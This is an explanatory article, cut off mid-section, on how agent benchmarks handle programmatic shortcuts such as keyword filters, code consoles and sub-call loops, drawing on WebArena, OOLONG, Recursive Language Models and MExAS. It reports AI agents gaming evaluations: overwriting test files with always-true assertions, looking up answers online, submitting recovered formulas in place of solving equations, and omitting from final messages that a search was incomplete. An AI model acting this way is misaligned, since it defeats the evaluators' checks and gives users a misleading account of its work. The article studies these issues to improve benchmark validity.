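# Rules against programmatic shortcuts in agent benchmarks

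## What a programmatic shortcut is and why a benchmark would forbid it

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI systems with one another and sometimes with people. Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are language models that act over many steps through tools such as a command-line shell, a web browser or a game interface. An agent calls a tool, reads the result and picks its next step until it submits an answer or exhausts its budget. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), a critique of agent evaluation, treats agency as a matter of degree. A system counts as more of an agent when its environment is more complex, when it needs less supervision, and when the model rather than fixed code decides what happens next.

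An agent's model works through a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools and memory and runs it step by step. Each run produces a trajectory, the recorded sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. Adding a Python interpreter to the harness therefore changes the system being scored, even if the model stays the same.

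A programmatic shortcut is code, such as a pattern match, loop, filter or search, that produces the answer without the reading or reasoning the benchmark's designers meant to test. To prevent these shortcuts, some benchmarks withhold the ability to run code or forbid particular uses of it. Whether a piece of code is a shortcut depends on what the designers meant to test. A sorting script is a shortcut in a test of whether a model can order a list unaided, but a normal way to work in a test of data analysis.

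Tampering with the test is a separate matter. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, by overwriting the test files with an assertion that is always true. Few people would call that skill. A keyword filter run over the documents the agent has to search is harder to judge, because it works on the task's own material and may well give the right answer.

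### Code from the developer and code from the agent

A developer can build the code for a shortcut into the agent before the test, or the agent can write it during the task.

The best-known example of developer-built code comes from WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on cloned websites, including copies of Reddit and GitLab. In mid-2024 an agent called STeP led its leaderboard with 35.8%, more than double the best baseline in the original WebArena paper. Kapoor and colleagues found that STeP's developers had hard-coded procedures for the specific tasks in the benchmark. Several tasks involve visiting a Reddit user's profile. Instead of finding the profile by looking at the page, STeP's procedure adds "/user/" and the user's name to the site's base address. This works until the site changes its address scheme. An agent may also call such procedures dozens of times in one task, so small risks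 compound. If each call works 98% of the time, 24 calls in a row all work only about 62% of the time.

Kapoor and colleagues do not accuse STeP's developers of wrongdoing. The developers wanted reusable procedures for tasks known in advance, and their design suits that aim. But the leaderboard misleads people who use it to choose a web agent for other sites. Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmark designers should prevent this, because closing off shortcuts once is much easier than inspecting every agent for them. Their main remedy is a held-out test set made up of tasks, or whole websites, that agent developers have never seen.

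Held-out tasks are much less effective against code that the agent writes itself, because the agent can write new code for each task. In *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations*, Linghu and Wang (2026) had a coding agent attempt 290 tasks five times each. Each task called for a program that solves an equation numerically. The designers had started from a known solution and computed the rest of the problem data from it, so the agent could work out the solution from the data. Of 1,162 passing runs, 125 returned the exact solution instead of a numerical one. In 120 of these, the program evaluated the recovered formula. In the other five, it ran a real solver but then submitted the formula's values. No developer had supplied the shortcut, and the prompt had not forbidden it.

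### Construct validity and task validity

In psychological testing, the construct is the ability a test is supposed to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects that ability and not something else. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. It recommends measuring the phenomenon "and only the phenomenon". Its examples of confounds are strict output formats and complicated instructions, which can make a model fail even though it has the ability under test. Code is also a confound, because it can raise the score of a system that lacks the ability.

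Zhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of validity in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Outcome validity holds when a positive result from the grader indicates that the agent completed the task. Task validity holds when a task is solvable if and only if the agent has the target ability. Of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven had flaws in task validity.

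Zhu and colleagues' most quoted finding concerns tau-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests under a company's rules. In the airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer asks to change a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change, and the agent should refuse. The grader passes such a task if the reservation database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues present this as a breach of task validity, but their item-by-item assessment lists it under outcome checks, so the distinction between the two categories is not sharp.

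*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) re-graded public tau-bench airline runs and found that tasks whose reference solution only reads the database still pass whenever the agent does not change the database, so an agent that does nothing passes them. The successor benchmark, tau2-bench, has since changed the grading criteria of 14 of its 50 airline tasks.

The do-nothing agent contains no clever code, but it shows that a shortcut breaks one half of "if and only if" by letting an agent without the ability pass. A programmatic shortcut can do this even when the grader works perfectly, since the answer it produces may be correct. Banning code is an attempt to fix this, but it can break the other half of the condition, that an agent with the ability must be able to pass. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of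 AI agents*, cite evaluations in which supplying a missing tool raised performance by more than 10%. Removing a tool to keep a test pure will make some capable agents fail.

### A thousand customer messages

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 customer messages and asks which ones complain about delivery. In fact, 200 do. The agent writes a filter for words like "delivery", "late" and "courier". The filter returns 180 messages, and 120 of them are delivery complaints.

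If the benchmark asks only for the number of complaints and allows a 10% margin, the agent passes, because 180 is within 10% of 200. But the list it counted is poor. Its precision, the share of returned messages that are complaints, is 120 out of 180, or 67%. Its recall, the share of true complaints that it found, is 120 out of 200, or 60%. The filter wrongly included 60 messages (such as "thanks for the quick delivery") and missed 80 complaints (such as "my parcel never came"), and these errors mostly cancel in the total. Plain accuracy would also make the filter look better than it is. The filter sorts 860 of the 1,000 messages correctly, but an agent that returned an empty list would sort 800 correctly.

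A good score from such a filter would show that the agent can guess which words complaints use and write a pattern to match them, but not that it understood any given message. The model would never have processed most of the messages.

When a model reads item by item, it judges the meaning of each text itself instead of using a keyword rule, so a good score shows comprehension. At 1,000 messages, a good score also shows that the model can sustain its performance over a long input. Models tend to get worse as their input grows, so a low score could result from either poor comprehension or the length of the input.

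The agent could also write a loop that makes one sub-call (a call to a language model from inside a program) per message. The program would send each message to a model with the question "is this a complaint about delivery?" and collect the ones that get a yes. The keyword objection no longer applies, because a model has judged every text. But the agent that wrote the loop has shown only that it can divide a job, phrase a question and combine the answers, and a different model may have done the comprehension. The loop is a shortcut if the benchmark is meant to test one model's sustained reading, but probably not if it is meant to test whether each message is judged correctly.

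Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) ran something close to this three-way comparison in *Recursive Language Models*. One of their benchmarks, OOLONG, requires a model to label nearly every entry in a long list by meaning and then aggregate the labels. GPT-5 scored 44.0 when it read the list directly, 36.0 when it could handle the list through code but make no sub-calls, and 56.0 when it could also make sub-calls to the smaller GPT-5-mini. The gaps are rough because there were only 50 tasks, but the order fits the customer-message example, since code did worst without sub-calls to do the reading and best with them.

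An agent has also used this kind of filter in practice, at much larger scale. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) asked agents to find every statement contradicted by its accompanying passage in a collection of 290,956 pairs. An agent running GPT-6.1-Sol printed 295 of them, wrote rules keyed to negations, numbers, actions and dates, and refined the rules over several rounds. It returned 3,260 pairs, of which 2,057 were right, for a precision of 63% and a recall of 17.7%. Almost 99% of the collection was never shown to the model. Yet on samples of 100 documents from each of the benchmark's ten tasks, the three agents in the study averaged 93% to 94% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The low recall at scale therefore mostly reflects the decision to filter, and is weak evidence about whether the model can recognise a contradiction.

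### Why forbid it

Designers most often say they forbid shortcuts to isolate one ability. *SpecFirst* (2026) studies how agents rebuild a program by observing its behaviour. It forbade agents to download the original source code or disassemble the program, because either would "confound the results". An agent that has the source code doesn't need to work out what the program does from its behaviour.

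Comparison with people supplies another reason. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified*, the testing policy for a family of abstract puzzle benchmarks, aims at the same procedure for every test-taker, human or AI, so that none has extra information or strategy. For its interactive benchmark, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the human testers received the same instructions and the same list of available actions as the models. A model that could write a search program while the people pressed buttons would be sitting a different exam. (Giving the people a laptop would also restore the balance, at the price of testing their programming.)

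Comparisons between models are also less reliable when their harnesses steer them towards different methods. In the MExAS tests, Claude Opus 5.5 ran in a harness with built-in support for sub-agents and split the reading among them in 99 of 100 runs, while the two OpenAI models ran in another harness and relied on rules. Opus had an average recall of 81.9%, compared with 62.8% and 69.6% for the OpenAI models. It is hard to say how much of that gap is due to the model and how much to the harness. The gap would be easier to interpret if every agent had to use the same method.

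Designers may also forbid shortcuts to keep a benchmark difficult. They often make a task harder by making it longer, but added length makes it barely harder for a script. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab built a variant of OOLONG in which the answer depends on nearly all pairs of entries, so the work grows with the square of the length. GPT-5 scored 0.1 on it when reading directly and 58.0 with code and sub-calls. A designer who relied on length to keep the test hard would have to forbid code or find another source of difficulty.

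### The objection from ordinary use

People use tools, and so do the agents that companies deploy. An analyst with 1,000 messages would use search or a spreadsheet before reading all of them, and an employer would find it odd to forbid this. On this view, a benchmark that forbids code measures something nobody will ask an agent to do, and choosing the right program is a large part of the intelligence worth measuring.

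The evidence for this is good when the input is too long for the model to read. On questions that came with 1,000 documents, totaling 6 to 11 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), GPT-5 alone scored zero because the text did not fit in its input. With code and no sub-calls, it scored 88.0. If a benchmark banned code on these questions, it would record a failure that users with a shell would not see.

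Rules against tools also shape the tasks themselves. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score would therefore not predict how it handles larger numbers. Designers also do not always foresee the best solution. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in tau2-bench by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

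Much of this dispute depends on who will use the score. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish model evaluation, a scientific question about what makes models better, from downstream evaluation, which helps someone choose a system for a job. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method improved a model's reading has good reason to remove the filter, but a company choosing an agent to sort its complaints has almost none, though it should insist on precision and recall rather than a count. The objection to a ban succeeds only if the designers present the score as a forecast of performance at work, and they often don't say whether it is one. The UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* includes an item on whether a benchmark states how the abilities it targets relate to what it measures, and another on whether it reports the score of a trivial agent.

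### What designers can do about it

The simplest way to prevent programmatic shortcuts is to withhold the tool for running code. The ARC Prize Foundation leaves code execution off by default and declares any exception in its published configuration files. This approach needs no policing, but it also prevents legitimate uses of code, and it is impossible when the task is to write software.

A written rule lets agents keep the shell but forbids some uses of it. Without enforcement, the rule works only to the extent that agents are willing to obey it. SpecFirst uses an automated judge to inspect the agent's command history and gives any violation a score of zero. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark on rebuilding programs from scratch, tells agents in the prompt not to search for the original source and also blocks internet access.

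Designers can also rework the task so that the shortcut no longer helps. For the customer messages, they could grade the list instead of the count, or include more complaints that don't contain the obvious words. Linghu and Wang wrote 32 further tasks whose equations have no closed-form solution, so the agents had no formula to recover.

Reporting separate scores avoids the choice between the two views, but it requires more runs or closer inspection. In Linghu and Wang's main test, 80.1% of runs passed, but only 71.5% passed by solving the equation. Under a second prompt, which forbade the shortcut, 78.4% passed, all by solving the equation. The first prompt therefore has the higher pass rate, but the second has the higher rate of solved equations, by about seven points, and a reader who saw only one of the scores would miss this disagreement.

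Checking logs can catch what the other measures miss. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of agents across many benchmarks, reports that its logs showed agents looking up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests agents on an archive of scanned financial records, reclassified 13 passing attempts as failures because the agents took their figures from outside the archive. It let four other passes stand, although their figures appeared in no tool output, because the grader checks only the final number.

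Logs can also attribute actions to an agent that it never took. Liu examined 2,334 public records of tau-bench airline runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and found that 68% contained actions that the grader had carried out but the software had stored as the agent's. In 58 of those records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the log listed the complete reference solution as its work.

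## Reading large collections of text: keyword filters, loops and item-by-item judgement

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, a model must find one detail hidden in a long, unrelated text. In RULER, a benchmark that includes such a test, the detail is a "special magic number". An agent with a shell can search for the words "magic number" and find the answer without reading the rest. A longer text barely makes this search harder.

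Strong models can manage without the search. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) gave 20 RULER questions to two openly available models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and both answered all of them correctly from the text alone. Adding sub-calls and a Python console, which is the right tool for such a simple search, lowered DeepSeek's accuracy to 85% and Kimi's to 90%, and raised DeepSeek's average time per question from 3.6 to 89.3 seconds. When Wang let the sub-calls make their own sub-calls, DeepSeek ignored the text for one question and listed the "magic numbers" of nuclear physics instead.

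Harder versions hide several needles among decoys of the same kind, but code can handle these too. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a model with a Python console on texts of up to 64,000 tokens with two needles, then tested it on texts of 2 to 4 million tokens with eight. It generalised better than the same model without a console, because the program that solved the short version also solved the long one. To test reading, a designer needs questions that can't be answered by searching for particular words.

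### How OOLONG makes nearly every line matter

Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) set out to write such questions in *OOLONG*, a benchmark they released in November 2025. It has two halves, one synthetic and one drawn from real conversations.

For the synthetic half, Bertsch and colleagues took ten existing datasets of short texts with category labels. One labels text messages as spam or not spam, another labels news items by topic, and a third labels questions by the type of answer they call for. The researchers combined texts from one dataset into a long list, gave each entry a date and a user ID, left out the labels, and then asked questions about the missing labels.

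Counting questions ask which label is most common, or how many entries have a given label. User questions ask the same about entries from particular users. Timeline questions ask how the mix of labels changed after a certain date or between months. The model has to work out the missing labels before it can answer any of these questions, and most of them require nearly the whole list.

Keyword search only partly helps to classify questions. "What is one of the languages of the Sioux?" belongs to the category "entity", but no word in it indicates that. A filter can still do better than chance because other questions contain clues. For example, the answer to a question that begins with "where" is usually a place.

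Bertsch and colleagues wanted the individual judgements to be easy, so that a low score would reflect the length of the list. They chose datasets they could easily label themselves. They also had two weaker models label every entry and dropped the entries that both got wrong, at most 0.635% of any dataset. They drew a new mix of labels for each list so that a model could not guess from the usual proportions. The lists run from 1,000 to 4 million tokens, with 400 test questions at each length.

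Answers that name a label, date or user must match exactly. For a number, the score is 0.75 to the power of the absolute error:

score = 0.75^|true count − answer|

An answer off by one scores 0.75, by five about 0.24, by ten about 0.06, and by 20 about 0.003. The keyword filter in the customer-message example, which returned 180 messages when there were 200 complaints, would therefore score close to zero.

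A model that reads every entry carefully can also score poorly under this formula. An entry in the dataset of questions averages 39 tokens, so a list of 128,000 tokens holds roughly 3,000 entries. A model that labels 99% of them correctly still makes about 30 mistakes. If those mistakes put one label's count off by five, the answer scores 0.24. Questions about which label is most common are more forgiving. Even a crude filter can answer them correctly when one label leads by a wide margin, so they protect against filters much less than counting questions do.

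### What the low scores measure

Of the 15 models with a score at 128,000 tokens on the synthetic half, only Gemini 3 Pro exceeded 50, with 62.4. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 48.0 and GPT-5 scored 46.4, down from 85.6 at 8,000 tokens. Newer systems have largely closed this gap. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the accuracy of strong model-harness combinations on existing long-input benchmarks as increasingly saturated.

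Bertsch and colleagues found that most of the difficulty behind the 2025 scores came from picking out the relevant entries and keeping a tally, rather than from understanding the text. When they gave four models the same lists with the correct labels written in, so that the models no longer had to judge any text, scores rose by only 0.79 to 10.9 points.

Some models often gave no answer. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions, compared with 83% for GPT-5, although GPT-5.2 was right more often on the questions it attempted (52.8% against 44.5%). DeepSeek-R1 gave no answer in 56.3% of 2,400 sampled runs, apparently because it tried to label every entry in turn before deciding which were relevant, and ran out of room. A designer who bans shortcuts might want this item-by-item reading, but DeepSeek-R1 scored worse than random guessing.

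This complicates the case for withholding code. Once the labels are known, a few lines of Python can count them perfectly, so the score of a model without code on the synthetic half depends heavily on how well it counts unaided. That is fair if the benchmark is meant to measure aggregation, as Bertsch and colleagues intend. But a designer who cares about comprehension would want to forbid keyword filters and allow counting code, and removing the console rules out both.

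### The loop that labels every entry

In a passage headed "An iterative system?", Bertsch and colleagues concede that a program could in theory solve the synthetic half by calling a model to label each entry and then adding up the labels with ordinary code.

They reply that such a program could solve many other benchmarks too. On a needle test, for example, it could ask a model about each sentence in turn. The reply is true, but it extends the objection to more benchmarks without answering it.

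They also argue that their set-up matches what people do, which is to upload a large file, ask a vague question, and seldom divide the task into parts for the model. This was a reasonable description of chat models in 2025, but it is a weaker defence now because an agent can divide the task itself. In the MExAS tests a year later, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson found that Claude Opus 5.5 used a median of 56.5 sub-agents per run.

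The paper's last reply is OOLONG-real, the other half of the benchmark. It uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which the players improvise a game of Dungeons & Dragons, and asks questions such as how many dice rolls an episode contains. Fans had already recorded the answers by hand. A player may discuss one spell for many turns or revise an event after it has happened, so a program can't label each line separately and add up the results.

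Bertsch and colleagues tested whether a simple agent could get around this by giving GPT-5 a keyword-based search tool and a way to run code. Its score was 16.15 points lower on one transcript and 17.67 points lower on two than when it read the text directly. The agent had only five steps and could not make sub-calls to do the reading, so the result is stronger evidence against search than against loops.

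Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab ran a better test, using the model Qwen3.8-27B on OOLONG-real transcripts of about 175,000 tokens. It scored 20.7 when it read the text directly, 20.6 with a Python console, and 33.3 when its code could also make sub-calls. After further training on synthetic tasks, the version with sub-calls scored 49.5. Bertsch and colleagues were right that search does not solve the tasks on these transcripts, but dividing the transcripts up helps much more than their argument implies.

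### How a Recursive Language Model works

The harness with sub-calls in that comparison is a Recursive Language Model, or RLM, the method that Zhang, Kraska and Khattab introduced. It works much like the loop that Bertsch and colleagues had imagined, except that the model writes the loop itself. A run goes as follows:

1. The harness starts a Python session and stores the entire input in a variable. The model sees the question and some facts about the variable, such as its length and first few characters, but not the whole text.
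2. The model writes code to inspect the variable, for example by printing the first 10,000 characters to see how the text is laid out.
3. The harness runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of whatever it printed. The variables stay in memory for the next step.
4. The model writes code that slices the text and passes each slice, with a question, to a function that makes a sub-call. The code can do this inside a loop and store all the replies.
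5. The model combines the stored replies, puts the final answer in a variable, and stops.

On an OOLONG question, the program might split the list into batches, use sub-calls to read and label every entry in each batch, and then count the labels in Python.

The loop in step 4 is the important difference from an ordinary agent with helpers. An agent that has to write out each request to a helper can make only a limited number before it runs out of room, while a short loop can make thousands, or one for every pair of entries. Because the answer is stored in a variable, it can be longer than anything the model could write out itself.

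Zhang, Kraska and Khattab use "recursion depth" to mean the number of levels of sub-calls. At depth 0, the model has the console but no sub-calls. At depth 1, its code can call an ordinary language model. At greater depths, the models it calls get consoles and sub-calls of their own.

### Separating filtering from judgement

Depth 0 is useful because it leaves the model with filters, patterns and counters but no second reader. Comparing it with depth 1 gives a rough measure of how much a task needs judgement about meaning. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab ran GPT-5 both ways, with GPT-5-mini answering the sub-calls:

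| GPT-5 set-up | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of input in tokens | 131,000 | 32,000 | 6–11 million |
| Text in the prompt, no code | 44.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 (over the limit) |
| Code, no sub-calls | 36.0 | 43.9 | 88.0 |
| Code, one level of sub-calls | 56.0 | 58.0 | 91.3 |
| Code, three levels of sub-calls | 58.0 | 76.0 | 92.0 |

Answering a BrowseComp-Plus question requires piecing together a few documents out of 1,000. Filtering accounted for nearly all of the score, and one level of sub-calls added only 3.3 points.

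GPT-5 scored eight points lower on OOLONG with the console alone than without it. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab describe runs in which a model without sub-calls resorted to keyword rules to guess the labels, while the same model with sub-calls labelled the text line by line.

OOLONG-Pairs, a variant of OOLONG, has 20 questions that each require listing every pair of entries that meets some condition, and answers are scored by F1. At 39 tokens per entry, a list of 32,000 tokens holds about 800 entries, which form about 320,000 possible pairs. GPT-5 had little chance of checking them all without code, and the answer could be too long to write out. Code can form the pairs instantly once it has even crude labels for the entries. This is probably why the console alone raised the score from 0.1 to 43.9. Sub-calls added another 14.1. The plain model's score of 0.1 is therefore weak evidence that it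 couldn't understand the entries.

Treating depth 0 as pure filtering is a problem, however, because Zhang, Kraska and Khattab used different system prompts for the two conditions. The worked examples in the depth-1 prompt split a text into chunks and query a model about each one, while the main example in the depth-0 prompt searches for chunks that contain the words "magic" or "number". They also report that changing the examples in the depth-1 prompt had a large effect on OOLONG scores. Some of the eight-point loss may therefore come from the keyword-search example in the depth-0 prompt.

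GPT-5 did not have to filter either. The OOLONG lists would have fitted in its context window (the most text it can take in at once, 272,000 tokens), but the harness shortened whatever the code printed, which made direct reading awkward. OpenCode, a coding agent that can work through a file, scored 52.0 with GPT-5 when it received the list as a file and 32.0 when the list was in its prompt. Access to code seems to harm performance less when the agent can still read the text easily.

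The study's second model, Qwen3-Coder, is also an exception to the pattern, because code helped it even without sub-calls. It scored 36.0 on OOLONG from the text alone, 43.5 with the console but no sub-calls, and 48.0 with one level of sub-calls. The only result the two models share is that sub-calls beat code alone. Even that did not hold for Qwen3-Coder at greater depths, where it scored 26.0 and then 32.0. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab attribute these lower scores to its frequent syntax errors.

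### Later tests

When Wang repeated the OOLONG experiment in 2026, adding a console and one level of sub-calls raised DeepSeek v3.2's score from 0.0 to 42.1 but lowered Kimi K2's from 86.6 to 60.0. A second level of sub-calls lowered the scores to 33.7 and 55.0, respectively.

These numbers need care. Wang ran 20 questions once per condition, on texts of at most 65,000 tokens, half the length that Zhang, Kraska and Khattab had used. DeepSeek's zero was also largely a matter of format. In a note on the run, Wang explains that the model had found the answers but wrapped them in long explanations, and the grader wanted a line such as "Answer: number". The jump to 42.1 therefore can't be taken as a gain in reading. Kimi's fall has a similar flaw, since with the console it often returned a line of Python that would print the answer instead of the answer. (Wang also misstates OOLONG's scoring rule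 as a straight-line penalty, but reports having checked the scoring code against the official version.)

The reproduction shows that adding a console changes how the model reads and also adds a programming interface that the model has to use correctly. Mistakes with the interface can do more harm to the performance of a model that already reads well.

The comparison by Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, from November 2026, is larger and cleaner. They tested Qwen3.8-27B on eight benchmarks with the plain text, with a console, and with a console and sub-calls. This time the harness with the console alone did not shorten printed output, so the model was free to print the text and read it. Five of the eight, with the overall average, show how much the effect varies:

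| Qwen3.8-27B | Plain text | Console | Console and sub-calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 34.7 | 64.8 |
| CorpusQA | 28.2 | 49.6 | 48.4 |
| OOLONG-real | 20.7 | 20.6 | 33.3 |
| CTC-Bench | 7.9 | 12.4 | 19.1 |
| ExpertLongBench | 58.2 | 29.8 | 53.1 |
| Average of all eight | 30.5 | 36.5 | 46.1 |

On CorpusQA, the console alone did as well as the console with sub-calls. On OOLONG-real, the console alone made no difference, and on ExpertLongBench, which has the shortest texts of the eight at about 31,000 tokens, it nearly halved the score. On BrowseComp-Plus, sub-calls added 30 points, compared with three in the earlier result, but this time the model was smaller and had to search the full collection of about 456 million tokens. How well a filter works evidently depends on how much text it leaves for the model to read.

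Qwen3.8-27B made at least one sub-call in only 43.2% of its runs with the harness that offered them. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab then trained it on about 9,500 example runs with synthetic tasks. The trained model made sub-calls in 97.4% of runs, and its average score rose from 46.1 to 58.5. The score of a model without this training, when given a console and sub-calls, thus partly reflects whether it delegates the reading.

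### Rules and readers in larger collections

Stronger agents faced the same choice in the MExAS tests. The two OpenAI models used keyword rules, and their recall fell as the collections grew. They found 80.0% and 84.3% of the target documents on a tenth of each collection, but 48.4% and 53.1% on the full collections. Claude Opus 5.5 used sub-agents, and its recall fell only from 84.2% to 81.2%.

Zhang, Roth and Wolfson traced some of the losses to individual rules. In one task, the agents had to find claims that a table or passage refutes, and GPT-6 Astra screened the claims by how many words they shared with their evidence. One false claim swapped two reviewers' ratings. Both numbers appeared in the evidence, so the rule discarded the claim as consistent. Of the 404 answers Astra missed in this run, 269 never reached the model.

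On three of the tasks, these agents returned a target document 91% of the time when most of its text had been displayed to them. This suggests that reading more would have fixed much of the problem, but the figure probably overstates the benefit of reading because the agents tended to print documents their rules had already selected.

Zhang, Roth and Wolfson also built a system very similar to the iterative one that Bertsch and colleagues described, in which a fixed program has a cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, read every document. It reached 80.8% recall for $29, compared with 81.9% for $317 with Opus 5.5. GPT-6.1-Sol with its keyword rules cost $36 and reached 62.8%. Reading every document was therefore cheaper than filtering by keyword, although the usual argument for a filter is that it saves money.

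But the loop's precision was only 43.5%, so more than half of what it returned was wrong. When targets are rare, precision can be low even if the reader judges most texts correctly. Suppose 500 documents out of 10,000 are targets. A reader that catches 81% of them finds 405. If it also wrongly flags 5.5% of the other 9,500, it adds about 520 false ones, and its precision is only 44%.

Opus 5.5 had a related problem when it combined its sub-agents' reports. In the search for contradicted statements, the sub-agents marked 5,161 documents as "uncertain", and Opus included all of them after looking at 30. Recall on this task was 79.7%, far above the 17.7% that GPT-6.1-Sol got with rules, but precision was 54.9%. In the search for medical errors in clinical notes, Opus told its sub-agents to expect errors in about half of the notes. The true share was 3.8%, and the sub-agents flagged 7.4%. Opus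 made these mistakes in managing its sub-agents, so scores on a benchmark that allows loops will reflect management as well as reading.

Opus also skipped some of the text on three of the ten tasks, using keyword rules to choose which documents or excerpts its sub-agents would see.

A user often could not tell from the final answer which method an agent had used. In 184 of 200 runs with OpenAI models, the closing message did not mention that the search was incomplete. With Opus, 72 of 100 runs included a warning that results might be missing. Such a warning may matter more to a user in law or medicine than whether the agent filtered by keyword or read each item, because a user who knows that most of a collection went unread can at least order another pass.

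### Changing the task so that labelling is not enough

If a loop over single entries solves a benchmark, the designer can ask for something that no single entry reveals. OOLONG-Pairs does this only in part. *No More Free Lunch* (2026), which Amanda Bertsch of the OOLONG team co-wrote, goes further with CTC-Bench, whose tasks include finding three pairs of contradicting claims in a large set and matching questions to the documents that answer them.

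A claim that contradicts another may look ordinary by itself, so a keyword filter has nothing to match and a sub-call that judges one claim at a time has no label to return. A program could compare every pair, but 1,000 claims make 499,500 pairs. To finish with a reasonable amount of computation, the agent has to narrow down the candidates, which it can't do well without some understanding of the content. Qwen3.8-27B's scores of 7.9, 12.4 and 19.1 on CTC-Bench suggest that code and sub-calls help with this but don't make it easy.

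Pham and colleagues built LongHarness Bench partly because OOLONG's synthetic half can be solved by classifying each record and then aggregating the results. Two of their four tasks use ordinary text and two use program code. In one of the text tasks, the agent gets 120,000 tokens of documents about 160 people and has to find the five who meet every condition in a query. A condition such as "enjoys fruit" may appear as a fondness for watermelon, while a watermelon-scented candle is a decoy. A search for "fruit" would miss the fondness for watermelon, and a search for "watermelon" would also return the candle.

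GPT-5.6-sol got 58% of these questions right when it read the documents directly, 56% in OpenCode, 44% as an RLM, and 42% in mini-swe-agent, another harness with files and a shell. Code gave no advantage on this task, so the designers had no need to ban it.

The result was very different in the other text task, where the agent receives 700 memos and must find the 15 that conflict with facts established elsewhere. For example, one memo might put a teacher's class on Friday when two others, read together, put it on Monday. GPT-5.6-sol scored 44% from the text alone and 100% in mini-swe-agent, for about half the cost. Pham and colleagues had expected an efficient solver to build a table of the relationships and check it for conflicts, a job well suited to a program. They don't treat this as cheating. They aimed to compare harnesses on accuracy and cost, and a well-chosen program is a good answer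 for that purpose.

### Instructions to read each item

A designer could also leave the console in place and tell the agent to do the reading itself. A brief search of published prompts found no reading benchmark with instructions to judge every item and avoid regular expressions (patterns for matching text), keyword filters and loops. Researchers who want to rule out these methods usually withhold the console, as Bertsch and colleagues did in their main tests, or redesign the task.

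The closest wording comes from the system prompts for RLMs. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tell the model to "explicitly look through the entire context in REPL" (the Python console) "before answering". They also recommend sub-calls as especially useful for analysing meaning. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), a study of how agents and people reason over document collections, gives the same advice in a shorter prompt: "Use llm_query on variables to analyze semantics", where llm_query is the function that makes a sub-call.

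Neither prompt forbids anything. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab tell the model to look through everything even in the prompt for depth 0, a few lines above the example that searches for "magic" and "number". They do not report checking whether models obeyed. For Qwen3-Coder they added a warning against reading one item at a time, because the model would otherwise make thousands of sub-calls for basic tasks. If it has 1,000 lines to process, they tell it to send them in groups of five.

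These prompts also show why a ban would be difficult to word. One depth-1 example uses a regular expression to split a document at its headings, then has a model summarise each section. Another loops over the chapters of a book so that a model can read them in order. A rule against regular expressions and loops would forbid both, even though a model still reads the text in each case. A better rule would have to forbid code that decides what a text means while allowing code that passes the text to a reader. A keyword filter that only chooses which texts to read first falls between the two.

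Checking compliance is easier, at least roughly. To measure how much their agents had read, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson searched the output of the agents' tools for distinctive five-word sequences from each document. They counted a document as "never shown" if none of its sequences appeared, and as "mostly shown" if at least half did. A benchmark that requires agents to read everything could apply the same test and reject any run that left documents unseen. GPT-6.1-Sol's search for contradicted statements would have failed, since 1,523 of its 2,057 correct answers were documents it had never been shown. But the test only catches agents that skip the text. An agent could pass by printing every document and then letting a keyword rule decide.

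## Tower of Hanoi and competition mathematics with and without code

Unlike a keyword filter, which can only guess what a text means, a correct program for a puzzle with fixed rules solves it every time. Researchers who test reasoning with such puzzles have to decide whether a model may write that program. Apple's study *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) did not allow it, and the result set off a dispute that newspapers covered.

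They tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They chose four puzzles whose size they could vary:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. It may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, equal numbers of red and blue checkers face each other in a row with one empty square between them. They have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour.
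- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

The models had no tools and could write up to 64,000 tokens. They had to give the complete list of moves, and a simulator checked each one, so a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Each model made 25 attempts at each size.

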